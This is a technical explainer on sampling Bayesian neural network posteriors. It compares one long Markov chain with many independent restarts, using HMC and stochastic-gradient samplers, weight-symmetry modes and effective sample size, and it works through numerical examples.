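# Independent random restarts or a single long Markov chain for sampling neural network posteriors

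## Sampling the weights of a neural network: what is computed and how

A neural network makes predictions using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training searches for one good setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over a probability distribution of all possible settings. The averaged prediction is less certain when many settings fit the training data about equally well but give different answers for a new input. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers approximate it using settings drawn at random from the distribution. They can record many settings during one long run of a random process, or restart the process from new random weights for each setting. A compromise is to do a few long runs in parallel.

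### The posterior and the average over it

Write $w$ for the vector of all the weights and $D$ for the training data. The prior $p(w)$ describes which weight settings are plausible before any data arrive; the usual choice is an independent Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability of the observed training labels under a network with weights $w$. For a classifier, it is the product, over the training examples, of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior:

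$$p(w\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid w)\,p(w).$$

The posterior's normalizing constant is an integral over all possible weight settings, which is infeasible to compute. Samplers don't need it, because they use only the gradient of the log posterior or the ratio of the posterior's values at two points. With a Gaussian prior, the negative log posterior is the training loss plus a penalty on large weights, so a sampler's basic operation is the same gradient computation as in ordinary training.

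The prediction for a new input $x$ is the Bayesian model average:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_i).$$

Each $w_i$ on the right is one draw from the posterior. If the draws are independent, the typical error of the mean is $\sqrt{V/M}$, where $V$ is the variance of $p(y\mid x,w)$ across the posterior (Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning*). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many draws. A class probability lies between 0 and 1, so $V$ cannot exceed 1/4, and 100 independent draws keep the typical error at or below 0.05. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, which is the advantage of random draws over a grid. With ten grid values per weight, a small network of 850 weights would require evaluating $10^{850}$ networks.

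### Markov chains and warm-up

Producing the draws is the hard part. Markov chain Monte Carlo generates them as a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. The designer chooses the rule for moving between states so that the posterior is the chain's stationary distribution, which means that if the current state follows the posterior, so does the next one. Under fairly mild conditions, the distribution of the chain's state then approaches the posterior from any starting point.

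Fearnhead and colleagues illustrate this with a chain on the corners of a polygon. At every step it moves one corner clockwise, moves one corner anticlockwise or stays put, each with probability one third. Wherever it starts, its position becomes uniformly distributed over the corners. For a nine-sided polygon, their argument implies that the influence of the starting corner shrinks by at least a ninth every four steps, which leaves at most about 5% of it after 100 steps. But if there are two polygons with no connection between them, a chain that starts on one never visits the other. A posterior with widely separated modes (regions of high density with low density in between) can come close to this second case. The chain can cross between modes in principle, but crossing may take too long to be practical.

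The early states of a chain reflect its starting point more than the posterior, so practitioners discard them as warm-up, or burn-in. Choosing how many to discard is partly guesswork. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, plotted the quality of predictions against the number of discarded iterations. For a network that classified film reviews, they saw no trend and judged 10 iterations enough. For one that classified the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, quality rose slowly and levelled off at about 50 discarded iterations. Such a plateau is reassuring, but *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues, 2019) points out that no finite stretch of a chain can establish with certainty that the chain represents its target.

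### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The most exact sampler in common use for neural networks is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Physicists introduced it in 1987 to simulate quantum fields, and Radford Neal brought it to neural networks in the 1990s. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (Neal, 2011) explains it with a frictionless puck sliding over a hilly surface. The puck's position is the weight vector, and the height of the surface is $U(w)=-\log[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)]$, so valleys are regions of high posterior density. One iteration goes as follows.

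1. Give the puck a random push: draw a momentum $r$, with one Gaussian component per weight, regardless of the previous momentum.
2. Simulate the slide in many small steps of size $\varepsilon$. Each step updates the momentum by half, then the position, then the momentum by the other half: $r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$, then $w\leftarrow w+\varepsilon r$, then $r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$.
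3. Compare the total energy $H=U(w)+\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$ at the start and the end. Accept the end point with probability $\min[1,\exp(H_{\text{start}}-H_{\text{end}})]$. After a rejection, the old weights count a second time as the next state.

A perfect simulation would conserve energy, so the sampler would accept every proposal. Finite steps introduce an error, and the Metropolis–Hastings correction in step 3 keeps that error from changing the stationary distribution. In one of Neal's examples, the energy rises by 0.41 over the trajectory, so the sampler accepts the proposal with probability $\exp(-0.41)$, or 66%. The momentum lets the chain travel a long way in a consistent direction instead of wandering back and forth as simpler samplers do.

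The method takes a lot of computation because every small step needs a gradient over the whole training set. Izmailov and colleagues used 70,248 such steps for each draw on CIFAR-10.

### Cheaper samplers that use mini-batches

Ordinary training avoids that cost by estimating each gradient from a mini-batch, a small random subset of the data. With 50,000 training images and batches of 100, a gradient costs one five-hundredth as much. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proposed, carries the trick over to sampling. It takes an ordinary training step and adds Gaussian noise:

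$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big(\nabla\log p(w)+\frac{N}{n}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\Big)+\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\varepsilon),$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set and $n$ that of the batch. The added noise stops the weights from settling at a single best point. There is no accept-or-reject step, since that would require a pass over all the data and cancel the saving.

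Welling and Teh's justification relies on small steps. The added noise has variance $\varepsilon$, while the unwanted noise from the random choice of batch has variance proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so the unwanted noise becomes negligible as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The rejection rate under a full test would also go to zero, but the chain moves more slowly. Fearnhead and colleagues note that most users keep the step size constant in practice, which leaves a permanent bias.

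Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) adds momentum. Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* that putting mini-batch gradients into HMC without further changes fails. Over time, the batch noise drives the distribution of states towards a uniform one. They therefore added a friction term to the momentum update, which drains the energy that the noise puts in. If friction and noise match, the posterior is again the stationary distribution of the continuous-time dynamics. In practice, however, a computer takes finite steps, and users seldom know the batch noise exactly. The simplest version of the algorithm sets the estimate of that noise to zero, which is correct only as the step size approaches zero.

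SGHMC also omits the accept-or-reject step, and one can't simply add it back. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) cites an argument by Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin that SGHMC effectively has an acceptance probability of zero. The accept-or-reject step has to compare each move with its reverse, and the reverse path cannot occur in the discretised algorithm.

### Three sources of error

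*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) splits the error of a sampled model average into three parts. Initialisation error remains while the chains still depend on their starting points. Discretisation error arises because simulating in finite steps gives a slightly wrong stationary distribution, which mini-batch noise distorts further. Monte Carlo error is the random scatter from averaging a finite number of draws.

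Monte Carlo, initialisation and discretisation errors need different remedies. Monte Carlo error falls with more draws, whether they come from one chain or many. Initialisation error falls only when each chain runs longer or starts somewhere better. If a thousand runs all stop too early, their results will be close to one another but wrong. More draws or chains do not remove discretisation error, which falls only with smaller steps or an accept-or-reject test. But smaller steps slow the chain, which makes the other two errors worse for the same computing budget.

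Researchers disagree about how much discretisation error matters. Izmailov and colleagues use full-data HMC because they regard mini-batch samplers as fundamentally biased. Sommer and colleagues also compute full-data gradients but drop the acceptance test, because keeping the acceptance rate steady requires smaller and smaller steps as the network grows. In their view, taking slightly smaller steps without the test already makes discretisation error negligible compared with the other two errors.

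Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on CIFAR-10 for 50 iterations at four step sizes, skipping the Metropolis–Hastings test but recording how often it would have accepted. Doubling the step size from $5\times10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ cut the acceptance rate from 46.3% to 22.2% but barely changed the log-likelihood of the predictions (higher is better), which went from −0.3406 to −0.3407. At $5\times10^{-4}$, the log-likelihood fell to −0.895. Predictions can therefore tolerate a fair amount of discretisation error, but the limit has to be found by trial.

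### Measuring the quality of predictions

The test log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model average gives to the true answer, averaged over examples held out of training. Sommer and colleagues report it as LPPD, for log pointwise predictive density. A probability of 0.9 for the correct class scores −0.11 and a probability of 0.01 scores −4.6, so confident mistakes lower the average sharply. In regression, the score uses a probability density, which can exceed 1, so positive values are normal.

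Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap between the predicted mean and the true value. It does not depend on the predicted uncertainty, so it can rank methods differently from log-likelihood. On a dataset of Boston house prices, Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC was slightly worse in RMSE than two approximations that need less computation, but significantly better in log-likelihood.

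Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. To compute it, one groups the test predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a classifier is 80% confident on each of 100 images and gets 70 right, the gap for that group is 0.10. A low ECE alone does not show that a classifier is useful, because one that ignores its input and always reports the overall class frequencies is also well calibrated.

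It also helps to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data themselves, which would remain even if the right weights were known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the weights, and more data would reduce it. For a numerical prediction the total variance splits exactly:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x,D)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_w[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x,w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_w(\mathbb E[y\mid x,w])}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

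Suppose a posterior consists of two equally likely networks that predict 2 and 6, each with noise variance 1. The aleatoric part of the predictive variance is 1 and the epistemic part is 4. A sampler that finds only one network gives an estimate of zero for the epistemic part, so the choice of sampling design matters especially for uncertainty.

Accuracy and log-likelihood on held-out data do not measure closeness to the posterior. Papamarkou and colleagues, for example, obtained highly accurate predictions from chains that had clearly failed to converge. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, observes that researchers still often use these scores to compare approximate posteriors, partly because the obvious alternative is intractable.

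### The three designs

Suppose there are $K$ independent chains and each supplies $S$ draws after its warm-up. Sommer and colleagues write the model average as

$$p(y\mid x,D)\approx\frac{1}{K\,S}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p\big(y\mid x,w^{(k,s)}\big),$$

and the designs differ in how they choose the two numbers.

One long chain means $K=1$ and a large $S$. The chain warms up only once, and the rest of the run produces draws. Izmailov and colleagues used this design for their small regression networks, discarding 10 HMC iterations and keeping 90. They also ran a single SGLD chain on images, with 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) of warm-up followed by 9,000 epochs that produced 900 draws. Neighbouring draws are correlated, so these 900 are equivalent to a smaller number of independent draws. The ratio of the first number to the second is called the autocorrelation time.

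At the other extreme, $S=1$ and every draw has its own random restart. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) used SGHMC this way to eliminate the correlation between draws, with 8 to 16 draws per posterior. Several of its experiments used 8 draws, each the end point of a separate run of 10,000 epochs, for a total of 80,000 epochs. A low learning rate was meant to let every run reach its stationary distribution. Even if all eight are perfect posterior draws, the typical Monte Carlo error in a class probability can be as large as 0.18.

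Running several chains and taking many draws from each lies between independent restarts and a single long chain. For their main CIFAR-10 results, Izmailov and colleagues ran three HMC chains from different random initialisations, discarded the first 50 draws of each and kept the next 240, for 720 in total. Sommer and colleagues instead use a warm start, beginning each chain at a network already trained by ordinary optimisation. Without further sampling, these networks would form a deep ensemble, which predicts with the plain average of its members' predictions. Each chain still spends 50,000 of its 60,000 steps on warm-up and tuning, and the last 10,000 supply either 1,000 or 100 draws, depending on how many the user can store.

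## Why the posterior has many modes and which of them change predictions

A single chain that stays in one mode is enough only if the modes it misses would not change the predictions. Most modes of a neural network posterior are copies of one another that make identical predictions, so missing them does not affect the model average. But some modes explain the data differently, and a model average that leaves them out will be wrong.

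### Swapping and flipping hidden units

Take a network with one input, one output and a single layer of $M$ hidden units, each of which applies the S-shaped function tanh:

$$f(x)=d+\sum_{i=1}^{M}a_i\tanh(b_i x+c_i).$$

Unit $i$ has an incoming weight $b_i$, a bias $c_i$ and an outgoing weight $a_i$. Because the order of the terms in the sum doesn't matter, swapping all three values between two units gives a different point in weight space but the same function, and $M$ units have $M!$ possible orders. Since $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$, reversing the signs of $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ together also leaves the unit's term unchanged, and $M$ units have $2^M$ patterns of such flips. Together, swaps and flips give $M!\,2^M$ equivalent settings.

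Two units therefore give $2!\times 4=8$ equivalent modes. *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling* (Egéa, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this network as a test case, fits its seven parameters to 100 noisy observations of a function with known weights, and reports eight modes. The true units, written as $(b,c,a)$, were $(1,3,2)$ and $(-2,3,2)$. Flipping their signs gives $(-1,-3,-2)$ and $(2,-3,-2)$, and the four sign patterns in two orders account for the eight modes.

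When Egéa and colleagues fixed the biases at their true values in the same experiment, only two modes remained. A flip would turn a bias of 3 into −3, which the fixed biases rule out, but a swap still works because both biases happen to equal 3.

For this family of networks, this count includes every equivalent setting unless a unit is redundant. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, attributes the proof to Sussmann in 1992. A unit is redundant if its incoming or outgoing weight is zero, or if another unit has the same incoming weight and bias, possibly with both signs flipped. So the eight modes of the two-unit network are eight copies of one solution.

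The number of equivalent modes grows very fast with network size, and in a deeper network the counts for the separate layers multiply. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) gives $1.31\times10^{254}$ for one layer of 128 tanh units and $2.58\times10^{54}$ for three layers of 16. No sampler can visit more than a tiny fraction of these modes.

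### Why the copies leave the prediction unchanged

A sampler doesn't have to visit every copy. The likelihood depends on the weights only through the function they produce, so it is the same at every copy. The Gaussian prior also has the same density at every copy if all weights share one variance, because swapping hidden units or flipping the signs of weights doesn't change the sizes of the weights. The posterior then has the same height and shape around each copy.

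Wiese and colleagues turn this into a statement about the model average. Suppose there are $S$ symmetries. Apart from a negligible set of borderline cases, one can cut weight space into $S$ regions that each contain one version of every function. If $R$ is any one of them,

$$p(y\mid x,D)\approx S\int_{R}p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

Each region holds $1/S$ of the posterior probability, so the factor $S$ turns the integral into an average over $R$. A chain that never leaves $R$ can still give the right prediction, provided it explores $R$ properly. Draws from several chains can lie in different regions without harming the prediction. This result depends on the prior. If unit 1 had a wider prior than unit 2, swapping them would change the posterior density, and the copies would no longer count equally.

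Variation in the weights is therefore a poor guide to uncertainty about predictions. Rügamer (2026) gives an extreme case in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, where unlimited data have identified the function exactly and the posterior consists only of reordered copies of the same network. The weights still vary from copy to copy, but the variance of the prediction is zero.

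### Modes that predict differently

Finding functionally distinct modes requires removing the copies. Yallup, Handley and colleagues (2022) did this in *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks* for a network with two inputs, two hidden units and nine parameters. Its task was a noisy version of the XOR problem, in which the label is 1 if the two inputs have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The training set had 30, 100, 10 and 80 points around the four corners of a square, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.5 added to their positions.

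They used nested sampling, which estimates the total probability of each mode, and found 14 modes with at least a thousandth of the largest mode's probability. They then restricted the prior to weight matrices of a form designed to admit only one version of each function. Two modes remained, and the averaged predictions showed no apparent change, which suggests that the restriction had removed only copies.

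Two distinct solutions with eight copies each would make 16 modes, not 14, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is the prior, which was uniform between −5 and 5. The hidden units use the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1, so flipping a unit also shifts the output bias. That shift could push some copies outside the prior's range.

The two remaining modes made visibly different predictions. Yallup and colleagues compared each with the full average on ten new datasets drawn with the same proportions and fresh noise. The mode containing the best fit to the training data did worse than the full average, while the other mode, which fitted the training data less well, did better. An optimiser that keeps only the best-fitting solution would therefore have chosen the mode that generalised worse. The full average drew a boundary between the classes that no single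 setting of this small network could produce.

The number of distinct modes depends on the data as well as the network. Wiese and colleagues fitted a tanh network with three hidden units to two artificial datasets, then removed the symmetries from the draws. This left one mode for one dataset and three for the other, each of the three giving a different curve through the data. They attribute the three modes to the network being too small to represent everything in the data at once, so it had several ways of capturing part of it.

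It is unclear how far this carries over to large networks. Yallup and colleagues expect more parameters to produce more competing solutions. Wiese and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume a small number of distinct modes, because methods that explore only a few regions already predict well. That evidence is indirect, since a method can predict well and still miss modes. The examples above show that distinct modes exist and can matter, but they come from networks with about ten parameters.

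### Low-loss paths between solutions

In larger networks, modes are less clearly separate. In 2018, Draxler et al. and Garipov et al. found curves in weight space that link separately trained networks with barely any rise in loss along the way, a phenomenon known as mode connectivity. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged et al., 2021) summarises this work and adds a theory of how spare units can create such paths.

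Suppose a network with $r$ hidden units fits the data perfectly, no smaller network can, and the solution is unique apart from the order of the units. The $r!$ orderings of its units are then isolated points in weight space. Now we add a spare unit with outgoing weight zero and change the weights as follows.

1. Change the spare unit's incoming weights until they match those of unit 1. The output stays the same, because the spare unit contributes nothing.
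2. Transfer the outgoing weight gradually from unit 1 to the spare unit, keeping the sum constant. The two units compute the same thing, so the output still doesn't change.
3. Unit 1 now has outgoing weight zero and is the new spare.

Repeating these moves reaches every ordering. Şimşek and colleagues prove that for smooth activation functions, one extra unit per layer is enough to join all the orderings into a single connected set. Farrugia-Roberts proves a similar result for tanh networks that also covers sign flips. If at least half the units are redundant, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two equivalent settings. Adding a third unit to the two-unit network above would therefore join the eight copies of its solution.

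The loss is constant along these paths, but the prior density is not. With the prior variance of 20 that Egéa and colleagues used, copying the incoming weight 1 and bias 3 onto a spare unit multiplies the prior density by $\exp(-10/40)$, or 0.78, which would hardly impede a chain. However, a chain spends its time where the posterior has most of its probability, so it may almost never enter a path that has high density throughout but is very narrow. Mode connectivity therefore shows that a chain can move between solutions without passing through bad networks, but not that it will do so in a reasonable time.

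The paths built from spare units also connect only networks that compute the same function, so following them adds nothing to the model average. Following the paths found in 2018 could change the average, because separately trained networks may make different predictions on new inputs.

Spare units also make restarts more reliable. Şimşek and colleagues trained networks from 50 random initialisations on data generated by a network with four hidden units. Only some runs reached a perfect fit with five hidden units, but all did with 45.

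### ReLU networks with more units than they need

Most modern networks use activations closer to ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so every solution has infinitely many rescaled versions. Rügamer, who studies networks with one hidden layer, points out that a Gaussian prior favours the version in which incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. He concludes that with unlimited data and no spare units, the posterior shrinks to the $M!$ copies that differ only in the order of their hidden units.

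That last step seems too strong. The argument shows that the best-scoring setting is unique up to reordering. But rescaled versions fit the data equally well, however much data there is, and a fixed prior does not sharpen as data are added. Each copy should therefore keep some width in the rescaling direction, though this width does not affect predictions.

When the network has more units than the function requires, the posterior contains continuous sets of equivalent weights in addition to the discrete copies. Suppose the function needs a unit with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 2, which contributes $4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Two units can replace it, one with both weights equal to 1 and the other with both equal to $\sqrt3$, since $1+3=4$. The squared weights add up to 8 either way, so the two arrangements have the same prior density as well as the same likelihood. In general, the two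 units can contribute any shares $c$ and $1-c$ of the original output, with the original weights scaled by $\sqrt{c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$. Each way of assigning the network's units to the required ones gives its own continuous set, and two sets can meet only where some unit's share drops to zero.

Rügamer takes both this splitting result and the distribution of the shares from *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026). The shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter $(p+1)/2$, where $p$ is the number of inputs. If two units share one job and there are five inputs, the density of one unit's share $c$ is proportional to $c^2(1-c)^2$, so fairly even splits are more likely than very uneven ones. The probability that a given unit has less than 1% of the job is about one in 100,000. In experiments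 with five inputs and up to 40 hidden units, Rügamer found that sampled shares closely matched the theory.

### Can a single chain leave its copy?

Rügamer also states that a single chain will "almost surely" (that is, with probability one) cover only one of the modes that differ by a reordering of units. The proposition considers samplers whose updates have the form

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta\,\Omega_t(w_t),$$

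and makes two assumptions. Reordering the units and then updating must give the same result as updating and then reordering, a property called equivariance. And a small change in the weights may change $\Omega_t$ by at most $K$ times as much. The argument is that boundaries of measure zero, where two units become interchangeable, separate the reordered copies, and that a chain which starts away from these boundaries will almost surely never reach one.

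A sampler that moves in discrete steps can cross a set of measure zero without landing on it, just as a person can step over a line on the floor, which has no area. Having measure zero therefore does not make a set a barrier.

In many cases the boundary doesn't divide the space. In the two-unit tanh network, each unit is a point in three dimensions. Let $v$ be the difference between the two points. Swapping the units turns $v$ into $-v$, and the units coincide only at $v=0$, so a path can easily go around the origin from $v$ to $-v$. Rügamer's definition of the boundary also includes settings where a unit contributes nothing. The settings where an outgoing weight is zero do divide the space in two, but a step can still jump across them.

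The proof relies on a theorem by Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*. Under the same two assumptions, they show that one update multiplies the distance between two units by a factor between $1-\eta K$ and $1+\eta K$, so distinct units can never merge if $\eta K<1$. They can still trade places. Yang and colleagues prove that the update preserves the topology of the set of units, but for a finite set of separate points this only means that the number of points stays the same.

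A simple counterexample satisfies both assumptions with $K=1$ and $\eta=0.01$. Two units lie in a plane, and each update moves them in opposite directions, at right angles to the line between them. The two moves add up to 0.01 times the distance between the units. After about 314 updates, the units have traded places, and the distance between them has grown by less than 2%.

Randomness causes a further problem. Rügamer acknowledges that the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a self-tuning form of HMC, violates the assumptions because it keeps drawing new momentum. SGLD has the same problem because it adds separate noise to each unit, so two identical units immediately drift apart, which equivariance forbids. More fundamentally, a chain whose distribution converges to the full posterior must eventually visit every copy.

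A sound version of the claim would have to limit how often the chain crosses between copies. For any surface that divides two copies, if no step is longer than $\delta$, the chain can cross only from within $\delta$ of the surface. Once the chain has converged to the posterior, the expected number of crossings in $T$ steps is at most $T$ times the posterior probability of that region. So the assumptions must imply a low posterior probability near the surface and limit the step size and the length of the run. The distribution of shares provides something like this low probability for ReLU networks with spare units, because shares close to zero are very rare when there are several inputs.

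The conclusion may still be roughly right in practice. Rügamer measured how often NUTS chains switched between orderings and found an expected number below one per chain, with more switches in wider networks. SGLD gave similar results. A rate argument would predict rare switching, but that does not mean chains never switch. The measurement can also miss gradual switches, because it matches the units in each draw to those in the previous draw and counts a switch only when the best match reorders them. If two units slowly moved around each other until they had traded places, no single match would reorder them and the count would stay at zero.

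This matters little for predictions, because a chain that stays in one ordering of the hidden units loses nothing. The proposition does not address movement between functionally distinct modes.

### How many chains would find every distinct mode?

If a chain tends to stay near its starting point, more chains are a surer way to find distinct modes than more draws per chain. Wiese and colleagues calculate how many chains are enough. They assume $\nu$ functionally distinct modes and a probability $\pi_j$ that an independently started chain visits mode $j$. Collecting all the modes then works like collecting a full set of cards from random packets. The expected number of chains needed is

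$$\mathbb E[G]=\sum_{q=0}^{\nu-1}(-1)^{\nu-1-q}\sum_{|J|=q}\frac{1}{1-\Pi_J},$$

where $J$ runs over all groups of $q$ modes and $\Pi_J$ is the total visit probability of the group. Markov's inequality then guarantees that fewer than $\rho$ chains are enough with probability at least $1-\mathbb E[G]/\rho$.

Their example has three modes with visit probabilities 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. The formula gives an expected 13.2 chains, and they conclude that 1,274 chains find all three modes with probability 0.99. Markov's inequality gives a loose bound, so this is far more than the 56 chains needed. The chance that $n$ chains all miss the rarest mode is $0.92^n$, which falls below 1% at $n=56$, and by then the chance of missing either of the others is negligible.

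The bigger weakness is that the formula needs the number of distinct modes and their visit probabilities, and nobody knows either. Modes that no chain has found can't be counted, and their visit probabilities can't be estimated from the chains. If the rarest mode had a visit probability of 0.001 instead of 0.08, it would take about 4,600 chains to find it with 99% probability. The calculation also holds only if every chain runs long enough to reach a mode. Even then, it only ensures that some chain visits each mode, not that the average weights the modes correctly. The underlying symmetry result covers finite sets of copies, as in tanh networks. Wiese and colleagues argue that similar reasoning applies to ReLU networks, but they leave those out of the formal result.

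The experiments compared one draw from each of many NUTS chains with the same number of draws from a single chain, using a small and a larger tanh network on nine regression datasets. The many chains matched or beat the single chain on test log-likelihood in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The largest gain was on a yacht dataset, where the larger network scored 3.31 with many chains and 0.15 with one. The single chain did better on a building energy-use dataset, scoring 2.38 against 2.07. Both approaches outscored deep ensembles of ten networks every time.

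This comparison holds the number of draws equal, but not the amount of computation. Each restart needed 1,024 warm-up iterations for its one draw, so the 1,274 chains needed about 1.3 million in total, most of which the single chain avoids.

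## The case for one long chain

The most obvious drawback of restarting is the repeated warm-up, but the classic case for a single chain also concerns whether the results are valid. In the early 1990s, statisticians disagreed about whether to average over one long run or many short ones. Geyer (1992), in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, argued that one run is enough if it is long enough, and that no number of runs gives a valid answer if each is too short. His examples were small statistical models, including one for the genotypes of 23 related people. The same reasoning applies to neural networks, but a long enough run may require more computation than anyone has available.

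### Geyer's argument

Convergence theory for Markov chains describes the average along a single run as the run gets longer. Under fairly mild conditions, the average over $n$ states of any quantity that depends on the weights, such as the probability that the network gives to one class for one image, has an approximately normal error with variance $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is a constant. For most practical chains, the starting point does not affect this limit. Adding more runs of a fixed length has no such guarantee, because the average then converges to the expected result of a run of that length, which may still depend heavily on where the runs began.

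A single chain also warms up only once. Geyer suggests discarding roughly as many states as it takes for the correlation with the starting state to become negligible, which is usually less than 1% of a run long enough to give precise estimates. Sommer and colleagues, by contrast, spend 50,000 of each chain's 60,000 steps on warm-up and tuning. Ten such chains leave 100,000 steps for drawing samples, whereas one chain with the same total budget would leave 550,000.

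Geyer accepts that several runs can reveal a problem, because runs that completely disagree must be too short. But agreement does not reassure him. His example is the "witch's hat" distribution, which has a thin peak in the middle of a wide, level brim. A sampler that changes one coordinate at a time can reach the peak only when all the other coordinates already line up with it. If the peak takes up a tenth of the range in each of ten dimensions, the chance that a given nine coordinates line up is one in a billion. Many short runs from random starting points will all miss the peak and agree with one another.

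One long run could miss such a peak too. Its advantage is clearest when a short run would probably miss the peak but a long one would probably find it. Suppose a chain on the brim has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the peak at each step, and the peak holds 99% of the probability. If a million steps are split into a thousand runs of 1,000, all starting on the brim, about 990 runs never find the peak, and averaging all the runs gives an estimate of about 0.5% for its share. A single run of a million steps typically finds the peak after about 100,000 steps and then mostly stays there, so its estimate is about 89% on average.

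Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar trap in real networks. They sampled ReLU networks that distinguish cars from planes in CIFAR-10 images, for example with 200 units per layer and 500 training images. With six or more hidden layers, the chains settled on a plateau that looked like equilibrium, and then the training and test losses dropped sharply. The plateau could last for millions of updates, depending on the sampler. If every run had stopped on the plateau, the test errors would have been similar across runs but too high. Baglioni and colleagues never saw a chain return to the plateau, so its share of the posterior probability cannot be estimated from these runs.

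Long runs can also mislead. One of Geyer's own runs showed no sign of trouble over a million iterations, but he had entered the wrong prior. The resulting posterior had infinite total probability, so there was no probability distribution for the chain to converge to. Starting one variance at a millionth would have exposed the problem. Gelman and Rubin argued for several chains in the same journal issue, and Gelman (2023) describes starting at least three as part of the standard workflow.

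### Autocorrelation and effective sample size

The correlation between a chain's states determines how many independent draws they are worth. Write $\rho_k$ for the correlation between the quantity of interest at one state and its value $k$ steps later, once the chain has converged. This is the lag-$k$ autocorrelation. If the quantity has variance $V$ across the posterior, the variance of its average over a long run of $N$ states is approximately

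$$\frac{V}{N}\Big(1+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\rho_k\Big)=\frac{V\tau}{N}.$$

The factor $\tau$ is the autocorrelation time, and $N/\tau$ is the effective sample size. With $\tau=50$, 10,000 states give the same error as 200 independent draws. Some authors define $\tau$ as half this value, so they write the effective sample size as $N/(2\tau)$.

Estimating $\tau$ takes some care because the estimated autocorrelations at long lags are mostly noise, and adding them all up gives an error that does not shrink as the run gets longer. For a reversible chain (one that, after convergence, moves from any region to any other as often as it moves back), each successive pair of true autocorrelations has a positive sum. One of Geyer's estimators therefore stops at the first pair whose estimated sum is not positive.

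He tested this and five other estimators on simulated series of 10,000 states with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.98, which corresponds to $\tau=99$ and about 100 effective draws. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean in only 87.5% to 91% of 200 simulations, so the error bars were somewhat too narrow even with that many effective draws.

### A chain that switches between two modes

A simple model shows what slow movement between modes does to the effective sample size. Suppose two modes, A and B, each hold half the posterior probability, and the chain switches mode with probability $p$ at each step. The quantity of interest is 1 in A and 0 in B, so its average estimates the weight of A. After $k$ steps the chain is in its original mode if it has switched an even number of times, which has probability $\tfrac12[1+(1-2p)^k]$. It follows that $\rho_k=(1-2p)^k$ and

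$$\tau=1+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-2p)^k=1+\frac{1-2p}{p}=\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With $p=0.001$, $\tau$ is 999, and a run of 10,000 steps gives about 10 effective draws, which is also roughly the number of switches in the run. The standard error of the estimated weight is $\sqrt{0.25/10}$, or 0.16, so the estimate for A could easily be 35% or 65% instead of 50%.

The estimate is noisy, but it converges to the right value, and this also holds for modes of unequal weight. Suppose the chain leaves A with probability $a$ per step and leaves B with probability $b$. In equilibrium it must move from A to B as often as from B to A, so if $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the weights of the modes, $\pi_A a=\pi_B b$ and

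$$\pi_A=\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If $a=0.0002$ and $b=0.0018$, the chain stays in A for 5,000 steps at a time on average and in B for about 556. This gives A its correct weight of 90% without anyone having to calculate the probability of either mode. For a posterior with several modes, this is the best argument for one long chain, provided the chain moves between them. Restarts don't weight the modes correctly in this way unless they also run long enough to switch modes.

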